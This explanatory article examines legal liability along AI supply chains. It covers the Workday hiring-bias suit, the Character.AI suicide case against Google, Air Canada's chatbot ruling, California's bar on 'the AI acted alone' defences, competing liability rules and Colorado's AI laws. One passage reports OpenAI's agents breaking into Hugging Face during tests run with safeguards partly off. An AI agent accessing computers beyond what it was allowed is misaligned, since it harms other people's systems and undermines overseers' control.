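The agent argument survived because the federal laws define "employer" to include any agent of an employer. Lin held that a supplier can be an agent if employers let it do part of their traditional work, and deciding who gets an interview is part of that work. By contrast, if an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because the employer chose the rule and the program only applied it.

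Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers that it does this. The lawyer accepted that nobody could accuse the employers of intentional discrimination unless they knew. So if the vendor could not be an agent, it seemed nobody would be liable. Lin thought Congress had included agents in the law to close this kind of gap.

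The judge had to assume at this stage that the complaint was true. She therefore ruled that a software supplier can be liable as an agent, but did not decide whether Workday's tools reject anyone. Workday's advertising counted against it, because its website offered to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

Mobley's record of rejections was enough for the case to proceed, but it would be weak proof at a trial. If every applicant had a 3% chance of getting through each application, regardless of age or race, about one in 20 of the people who applied 100 times would still be rejected every time. To win, Mobley needs figures for large groups of applicants.

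### What the 2025 certification decided

In May 2025 Lin certified a collective, which allowed Mobley to invite other people to join the part of the case about age. People have to sign up to join a collective, whereas a class action usually includes everyone who fits the description unless they opt out.

The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, covers people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020. It includes only applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, and only if the AI either passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

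Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone, so the collective had no members. But its Candidate Skills Match tool compares an application with the job advert and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin held that a "low" rating could count as a refusal to recommend, and left the parties to work out where the cutoff should be.

The company also argued that the applicants were too different to share a case. Some lacked the qualifications for jobs they had applied for, and employers could switch the AI tools off or ignore them. Lin replied that the main question, whether the system put older applicants at a disadvantage, was the same for everyone. Suppose 450 of 1,000 applicants under forty get a "good" or "strong" match, but only 300 of 1,000 similar applicants over forty do. That gap would be evidence against the tool whatever each employer did with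 the scores. Individual differences would matter later, when the court decides who should get money.

Workday warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period covered, so the notices might go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to leave people uninformed. But the ruling was a modest victory for Mobley. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that he had only a "low bar" to clear, and the ruling's immediate effect was only to let other applicants hear about the case and join it.

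The dispute over notices also showed how little each party can see. Workday stores the applications and can tell which customers have switched on its AI tools, but its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data without a court order. An employer can look at its own applicants but not other companies' applicants. An applicant usually can't tell whether any AI was involved. If the tools do put older people at a disadvantage, Workday was in the best position to find out, because it could have asked its customers for permission to test the scores across many employers.

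### Workday's defence

*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday. By September the applicants were also asking for a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Judge Lin to break up the age-discrimination collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined.

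Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. The case now concerns three tools, which two companies built and trained on different data. Each customer decides whether to use them and how to set them up.

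Workday also challenges the evidence, saying nothing shows that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. The applicants' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. The expert also did not analyse age, because it was missing from the data that Workday and others had handed over. In 2025 Lin had suggested estimating age from details such as graduation year, which would be less precise but might make up for the missing data.

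Finally, Workday points out that the applicants describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the tools as from nearly 500 that had not. Fewer than one in five of these employers used the AI, so it is fair to warn against blaming it for every rejection. But most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence, so the similar results are weak evidence that the tools made no difference. A useful comparison would be whether older applicants did worse, relative to younger ones, at employers that had the tools on than at those that had them off.

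The argument that employers decide is convincing if a recruiter reads every application and pays little attention to the score. It is much less convincing if a recruiter with 2,000 applications opens only those marked "strong", because the recruiter then chooses only among applicants the software has selected.

Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Her decision will determine whether the applicants can sue together, not whether the software discriminates. A ruling against them could still end most of their claims, because few people could afford a statistical study of Workday's tools to pursue a claim over one job rejection.

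### What Google is said to have supplied

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using the Character.AI app in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. The app lets people chat with invented characters, and he talked mostly to ones based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted to the app and that his mental health declined. She also alleges in her complaint that many characters insisted they were real people, that the company did not check users' ages, and that users could not block sexual content. She says she would have kept him off the app if she had known the dangers.

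Garcia sued Character Technologies, which made the app, along with its two founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled on their requests to dismiss the case. The *Order* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) sets out Garcia's account of Google's role, which Conway had to take as true at that stage.

By that account, the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, developed a chatbot model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They began work on their own company while still employed at Google and left in November 2021. Garcia alleges that the model behind their app was "invented and initially built at Google". From May 2023, Google also supplied the specialised chips the app needed, in return for a loan note that could convert into shares.

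In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model, and rehired the founders and several of their colleagues. The deal came five months after Sewell's death, so it cannot have contributed to his death, but it may help to show how close the two companies were. However, a Google spokesperson quoted in Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) says that the companies are "entirely separate" and that Google did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it".

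### Google as a component maker

In Florida, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into the product's design, and this made the product defective and caused the harm. Conway held that Google would not be a component maker just because the app used technology similar to what Google had published. But she let the claim proceed because Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips.

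If a similar idea were enough to create liability, anyone who publishes AI research could be held responsible for products made by strangers who had read it.

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires that it actually knew about the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. Being careless or providing a routine service is not enough. Conway allowed this claim too, because Google's employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA and because, according to the complaint, Google had adapted its cloud services to the startup's needs. The argument about knowledge seems the weaker of the two, since Google could have known that its own unreleased model might mislead people without knowing that another company was selling a defective app. A jury might well have agreed.

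The ruling suggests that cloud hosts are unlikely to be liable for a customer's product if they only rent standard machines to anyone who pays. The risk is greater for a host that tailors its service to one customer, has a financial interest in that customer and knows about the danger.

All the defendants argued that the app was a service, to which strict product liability does not apply, and that the US Constitution protected its output as speech. Conway held that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the missing age checks, but not where they concerned ideas the characters expressed. She was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage. She dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

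In January 2026, before any trial, Garcia, Character Technologies and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle, as did several other families with similar cases. They did not publish the terms. The settlement is not an admission that the allegations were true, and it left undecided whether Google supplied any part of the app, whether the design was defective, and whether it caused Sewell's death. No jury has yet tested the argument that a supplier like Google is a component maker.

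### When the nearest company cannot pay

If the complaint is right, Character Technologies had the most direct control over the harm. It ran the app and could have checked ages, changed how the characters talked or warned parents. But it was the defendant least able to pay. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. It announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported that month in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. That was little more than 1% of the value of its deal with Google two years earlier.

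In a bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets normally get paid first, and people with injury claims usually share what is left. Anyone who had not settled with Character Technologies by October therefore had a strong reason to look for a defendant further upstream.

How much a family gains from holding Google liable as well as the app's maker depends on the state. Suppose a court awards a family $10 million and puts 80% of the fault on the maker and 20% on Google. The maker is bankrupt and can pay only $1.6 million of its $8 million share. Under joint and several liability, Google would have to make up the difference, and the family would get the full $10 million. Florida has largely abolished that rule, so Google would normally pay only its own $2 million, and the family would get $3.6 million.

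Google's wealth isn't evidence that it did anything wrong, though it explains why a family would want to sue it. To be liable, a component maker must at least have made a real contribution to the defect. Without that requirement, the richest supplier in every chain would have to pay for harm caused by any product built on its services.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A claimant does not need to look upstream when the deployer is solvent and plainly responsible for the mistake. One example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small Canadian case that British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not allow applications after the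 trip, as another page on its website explained, and it refused to pay him.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. A customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

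Unlike the rulings on Workday and Google, the Air Canada decision was a final one on the facts, though it does not bind other courts. Nobody had to work out who had built the chatbot or trained its model. If a supplier was at fault, Air Canada could try to recover the money under its contract, and it was far better placed to do so than Moffatt. Holding the deployer responsible works for a fare refund, but Mobley had applied for jobs with many different deployers, and none of them could see the pattern he was complaining about.

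### Barring the excuse that the AI acted alone

California has since barred arguments like Air Canada's. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, enacted as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. When someone claims that an AI system harmed them and sues a defendant that developed, modified or used it, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The rule therefore covers the maker of a base model, the firm that fine-tunes it and the company that deploys it.

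The section does not make any of them automatically liable, because the injured person still has to prove a case under another law. The defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was more at fault. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025).

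Suppose an AI agent that runs a shop's accounts sends a customer's payment to the wrong person. The shop could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. But it could show that the agent's developer had hidden a known fault, or that the mistake was so strange that no reasonable business would have guarded against it. This last argument is close to saying that the agent acted on its own, since people often call an AI system autonomous because they could not predict what it would do. Courts will have to decide how far a defendant can go in describing an agent's behaviour as unforeseeable.

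The Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument without any such law, and many American judges would probably have done the same. The section's main benefit may be to spare injured people the cost of fighting that argument in court. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the section, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

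An early test came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST cites section 1714.46 and wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. LASST is not asking for damages. OpenAI called the break-in serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

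Even if the section applies and stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, LASST would still have to prove what people at the company knew. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), the group accuses OpenAI's employees or officers of causing the intrusion knowingly or by deliberately ignoring the risk. It bases this partly on OpenAI's decision to run hacking tests with some safeguards off.

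LASST may also have trouble showing that it is entitled to sue. Hugging Face suffered the break-in but has not joined the case. LASST says the incident harmed it by forcing it to divert staff and money to deal with the consequences. Section 1714.46 applies only when the plaintiff alleges that the AI harmed them, so OpenAI could argue that this indirect harm is not enough.

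## Where responsibility should fall: the competing rules

Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot, and Workday has to defend a lawsuit from job applicants who were never its customers. Judges reached these results mostly with laws written before such products existed, and lawmakers could choose different outcomes. Most proposals for assigning responsibility follow one of five rules. A hypothetical fault with round numbers shows how the rules differ.

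Fifty pharmacy companies use the same general-purpose model to read handwritten prescriptions. The model sometimes misses a decimal point and turns 2.5 milligrams into 25. If nobody acts, the expected loss is $1 million, or $20,000 per company. The model's developer could remove the fault for $100,000. Each company could instead spend $10,000 to catch the errors itself, for a total of $500,000. Either approach costs less than the expected loss, but the pharmacies' approach costs five times as much as the developer's.

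### The deployer answers for everything

Suppliers tend to favour this rule when someone sues them. Workday, for example, says employers made the decisions its critics complain about. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a mathematical model of a provider and the competing firms that build on its product, assumes that only the downstream firms bear the costs of accidents. It argues that the provider is hard to hold directly responsible because it does not fully control how those firms train and deploy the model.

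The best argument for the rule is simplicity. A patient knows which pharmacy sold the pills and does not have to find out who made the model. The rule also leads to prevention in the example, since each pharmacy company would pay $10,000 to avoid losing $20,000. In a good market, the developer might even repair the model instead, which would be cheaper. It could charge each customer $3,000 more and make a profit, while every customer saved $7,000. But customers would pay extra only if they could tell a repaired model from an unrepaired one.

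The main objection is that many deployers are too small or too poorly informed to prevent the harm. Suppose ten large chains account for $800,000 of the expected loss and forty small ones for $5,000 each. The small ones would not pay $10,000 to avoid a $5,000 loss, so $200,000 of harm would continue. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* also objects that placing the whole burden on one party makes that party liable for things it neither knows about nor controls.

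### Duties follow roles

BSA, a trade group for software companies, wants the law to assign different duties to developers, deployers and the "integrators" between them. Its *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* argues that this lets companies carry out their duties with the information they have, and that consumers are safer when the company best placed to act has to do so. Privacy law already works this way, with separate duties for companies that decide how to use personal data and companies that process it for them.

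Under this rule, companies know what they must do before anything goes wrong. But in the example, the result depends on what the lawmakers wrote. Prevention costs $100,000 if they required developers to test for misread numbers, and $500,000 if they required deployers to do it. If they required neither, the patients get the wrong doses. The fine must also be large enough to make compliance cheaper than violation. If a regulator catches one violation in ten, the fine must exceed $1 million to give the developer a financial reason to spend $100,000 on testing.

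The main objection is that some faults arise only when several companies' parts interact, so they may not belong to any one role. BSA also treats what each company knows as more or less fixed. As BSA says, a developer generally lacks information about how customers use its model, but it could ask them.

### The cheapest preventer pays

In 1970 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party can weigh the two costs and will prevent the accident when that costs less than the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar argument, from the economist Steven Shavell, to AI.

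In the example, the developer would be liable for the full $1 million and would spend $100,000 to avoid it. This rule leads to the cheapest solution more directly than any other. But a court has to know what prevention would have cost each company, and the developer has a reason to exaggerate its own cost. If it persuaded the court that the repair would have cost $600,000, the pharmacies would seem able to prevent the harm more cheaply.

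*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* raises the further problem that, when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears no liability will do too little. Suppose the developer's repair removes 95% of the errors, which leaves an expected loss of $1,000 per pharmacy company. Better staff training would remove the rest for $200 per company. If the developer pays for every error, the pharmacies have no financial reason to spend the $200.

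### Everyone is liable for the whole loss

The EU's Product Liability Directive imposes joint and several liability on manufacturers and the makers of their components. In August 2025, a Colorado bill proposed the same liability for AI developers and deployers. Consumer and labour groups supported the bill, while business associations said the liability would be too burdensome.

As in the bedside monitor example, the patient still gets paid if one company is bankrupt, but another may have to pay far more than its share. The rule also does not settle how the companies divide the loss, and that division determines who pays for prevention. The developer would repair the model if it expected to bear more than 10% of the loss, because its share would then exceed $100,000.

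Contracts can undo this. Patients are likely to sue the pharmacy they know. If each pharmacy company's contract caps what it can recover from the developer at $1,000, much as cloud contracts cap liability, the developer risks only $50,000 and has no reason to spend $100,000. The pharmacies would have to buy their own checks.

### Contribution, knowledge, control and capacity

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study that Microsoft helped fund, proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. The study is about regulated businesses such as banks. Under its proposal, the business that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible, but its suppliers would also be accountable for the risks they shape.

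This is probably the fairest of the five rules, and it can work well. Suppose a court assigns 60% of the loss to the developer and 40% to the pharmacies. The developer would repair the model to avoid paying $600,000. Each pharmacy company would face only $8,000, so it would not spend $10,000 on a check that duplicated the repair. If the developer's share were between 10% and 50%, both sides would have a reason to act, and they might duplicate the work or each wait for the other to do it.

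The main objection is that companies cannot easily predict their shares of the liability. The developer introduced the fault and can remove it, while the pharmacies know about the prescriptions and control the dispensing, but the study does not specify how much each consideration should count. A developer that expected to bear 5% of the liability would not repair the model, even if a court later assigned it 60%.

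Blycha and colleagues suggest a simpler version that divides an AI system into layers, from the computers to the records of what it did, and makes whoever controls a layer liable for its failures. That would work for a stolen password or a broken server, but it is harder to apply to a model that several companies have trained. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Supply Chains* that training blends contributions together, so it is difficult to tell from the finished model who caused what.

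### When the developer cannot foresee the use

So far the developer could have known that pharmacies were using its model. Suppose instead that it sold a general document reader, which customers might use in sixty different ways, and that each use would need its own $100,000 repair. Guarding against all of them would cost $6 million, far more than the harm. The pharmacies are now the cheaper preventers:

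| Rule | If the developer can foresee the use | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer answers for everything | Pharmacies pay $500,000 | Pharmacies pay $500,000 |
| Duties follow roles | Depends on who has the duty to test | Pharmacies pay, if the law makes deployers check their own uses |
| The cheapest preventer pays | Developer pays $100,000 | Pharmacies pay $500,000 |
| Everyone is liable for the whole loss | Developer pays $100,000 if it expects to bear over 10% | Pharmacies pay only if they expect to bear over half |
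| Contribution, knowledge, control and capacity | Developer pays $100,000 if it expects to bear over 10% | Pharmacies probably pay, because the developer's share shrinks |

Joint liability can produce the worst result here. If the companies always split the loss so that the developer bears 60%, no pharmacy company will spend $10,000 to avoid losing $8,000, and the developer does not know what to repair. The full $1 million of harm then occurs.

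None of the rules guarantees a cheaper solution, in which one pharmacy company tells the developer how it uses the model and the developer makes the $100,000 repair for all fifty. A law that protects developers from liability for unforeseen uses should therefore also require them to ask customers how they use the model. Otherwise a developer could save money by not asking, which would leave those uses beyond its accountability horizon.

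### How a weak safety rule can backfire

In the pharmacy example, either side could prevent the harm alone. Usually both contribute something to a product's safety, and a requirement for one changes how much the other does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled this as a game between a generalist, which develops a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. The game has four steps:

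1. A regulator announces a safety floor, a minimum level, for one or both companies.
2. The companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist raises the product's safety from zero to a level it chooses.
4. The specialist raises it further or leaves it alone.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. Otherwise their profits are:

- generalist: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

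Here β₀ is the safety level after the generalist's work, and β₁ is the final level. δ is the generalist's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs. Because the costs are quadratic, each further improvement is more expensive than the one before.

If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, each earns 0.5 for every unit of safety it adds. Each company's marginal cost is twice the safety it has already added, so it stops at 0.25, where the marginal cost reaches 0.5. Final safety is 0.50, and each company's profit is 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs, or 0.1875.

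Now the regulator requires the specialist, and only the specialist, to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.40. The product is already safer than that, but the rule changes what happens if the generalist invests nothing. Before the rule, the specialist would have stopped at 0.25 without the generalist's help, and the generalist would have earned only 0.125. Now the specialist has to reach 0.40, and it stays in business because this costs it 0.16 and earns it 0.20. The generalist also earns 0.20 and has no costs, which leaves it better off than with its previous 0.1875. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

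| Floor for the specialist only | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

With these numbers, only floors between 0.375 and 0.50 reduce safety. A lower floor changes nothing, and a higher one makes the product safer but leaves the specialist with no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor just below the unregulated level will reduce safety for any revenue split that gives each company a share.

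The result assumes that safer products earn more, since otherwise the companies would not have invested in safety without a rule. It also assumes that the generalist moves first and expects the specialist to obey the law, and that the specialist can make up for whatever the generalist leaves undone. The specialist may be able to add a missing filter for bad answers, but it is less likely to be able to fix a fault deep in the base model.

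The result also depends on the fixed split. If the companies chose the split that maximised their joint profit after learning of the 0.40 floor, they could give the specialist slightly more than 60% of the revenue. The generalist would then do better by continuing to invest, and safety would stay at 0.50. In the paper's own worked example, where the companies renegotiate the split, a floor of 0.49 reduces safety only from 0.50 to 0.49.

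A regulator might accidentally set a safety floor below the existing level, because one floor often covers many industries. In an illustration with one generalist and three specialists, a floor for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe. Floors for both the generalist and the specialists avoided this.

Suitable safety floors for both companies can even increase their profits. In the simple game, if the generalist has to reach 0.5 and the finished product 1.0, safety doubles and each company makes 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Without the floors, each invested too little because it paid the full cost of its own work but received only half the extra revenue. With the floors in law, each company can rely on the other to do its part.

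The model uses no data from real companies and leaves out lawsuits, so it cannot show how often rules backfire. But it gives lawmakers a reason to be wary of placing light duties on deployers and none on developers.

### What gets lost between companies

Several of the five rules depend on companies knowing what happens elsewhere in the chain. Hopkins and colleagues studied one kind of this information, the explanation of an automated decision. Suppose an employer must tell a rejected applicant what counted against her, but its hiring tool uses scores from other companies' models. The employer can't examine those models, so it combines their makers' explanations with its own.

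Suppose an extra year of experience adds 2 points to a skills score in one company's model, and each of those points adds 3 to the hiring score in the next company's model. The true effect of a year on the hiring score is 6 points. If both companies overstate the effect in their own model by 10%, the combined explanation gives 7.3 points, which is 21% too high. With five companies, it would be 61% too high. Random errors partly cancel out, but Hopkins and colleagues prove that the expected squared error can still grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

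In simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, the combined explanations became less like a direct explanation of the whole system as the chain grew longer and as each company used more suppliers. People who followed a combined explanation would also have had to change more about themselves to reverse a decision. The employer could avoid this by testing the whole chain directly, but one explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries, and the suppliers may charge for each.

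In a second experiment, on control, the researchers trained more than 10,000 image models to distinguish water birds from land birds, and constrained some of them to be equally fair to birds photographed on water and on land. The more strongly they imposed fairness on a base model, the more accuracy its fine-tuned versions lost when made fair. The constraint on the base model mattered more than the one added in fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes a model may therefore control less of its behaviour than a law based on roles assumes. However, fine-tuning changed only the last layer of each model, so a company that retrained more heavily might have more freedom.

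### Colorado's attempt

Colorado was the first US state to pass a broad law dividing duties between AI developers and deployers. Its AI Act, signed in May 2024, covered AI used to make important decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and lending. Developers had to document their systems' risks and limits, and deployers had to run risk management programmes and assess each system's impact regularly. Both had to report discrimination to the state's attorney general within 90 days of learning of it.

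Governor Jared Polis signed the act despite worrying about its effect on the technology industry, and expected legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on the changes, and the August 2025 bill that had proposed joint liability ended up only postponing the effective date to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the attorney general, Phil Weiser, then confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending.

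Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes on the bill of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

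The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, still divides duties by role but requires less, dropping the risk programmes and impact assessments. Developers must tell deployers about intended uses, kinds of training data, known limitations and important updates. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system, explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, and offer human review where "commercially reasonable". Deployers must also name the system's version and data sources on request, but only as far as the developer has supplied that information.

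For discrimination claims, the law adds something close to the rule based on contribution and control. Courts must divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame, and the law creates no new joint liability. A developer is not liable under this provision if the deployer used the system in a way the developer did not intend, advertise or agree to. The law also voids contract terms that would make one company cover liability for the other's discrimination, unless the developer met its disclosure duties and the use was unintended. This removes one way for a powerful supplier to shift liability to its customers.

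Enforcement looks limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a correctable violation. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need less than half of one extra employee.

In October 2026 the two sides were still arguing about the detailed rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the first duties take effect at least twelve months after the rules were final. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that the promise would not bind anyone later. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

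The law is due to apply from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that it covers organisations of any size, including non-profits, and that the state never put the original act into effect. By early December 2026, more than two and a half years after Colorado passed its first AI law, no company had been required to comply with either version.
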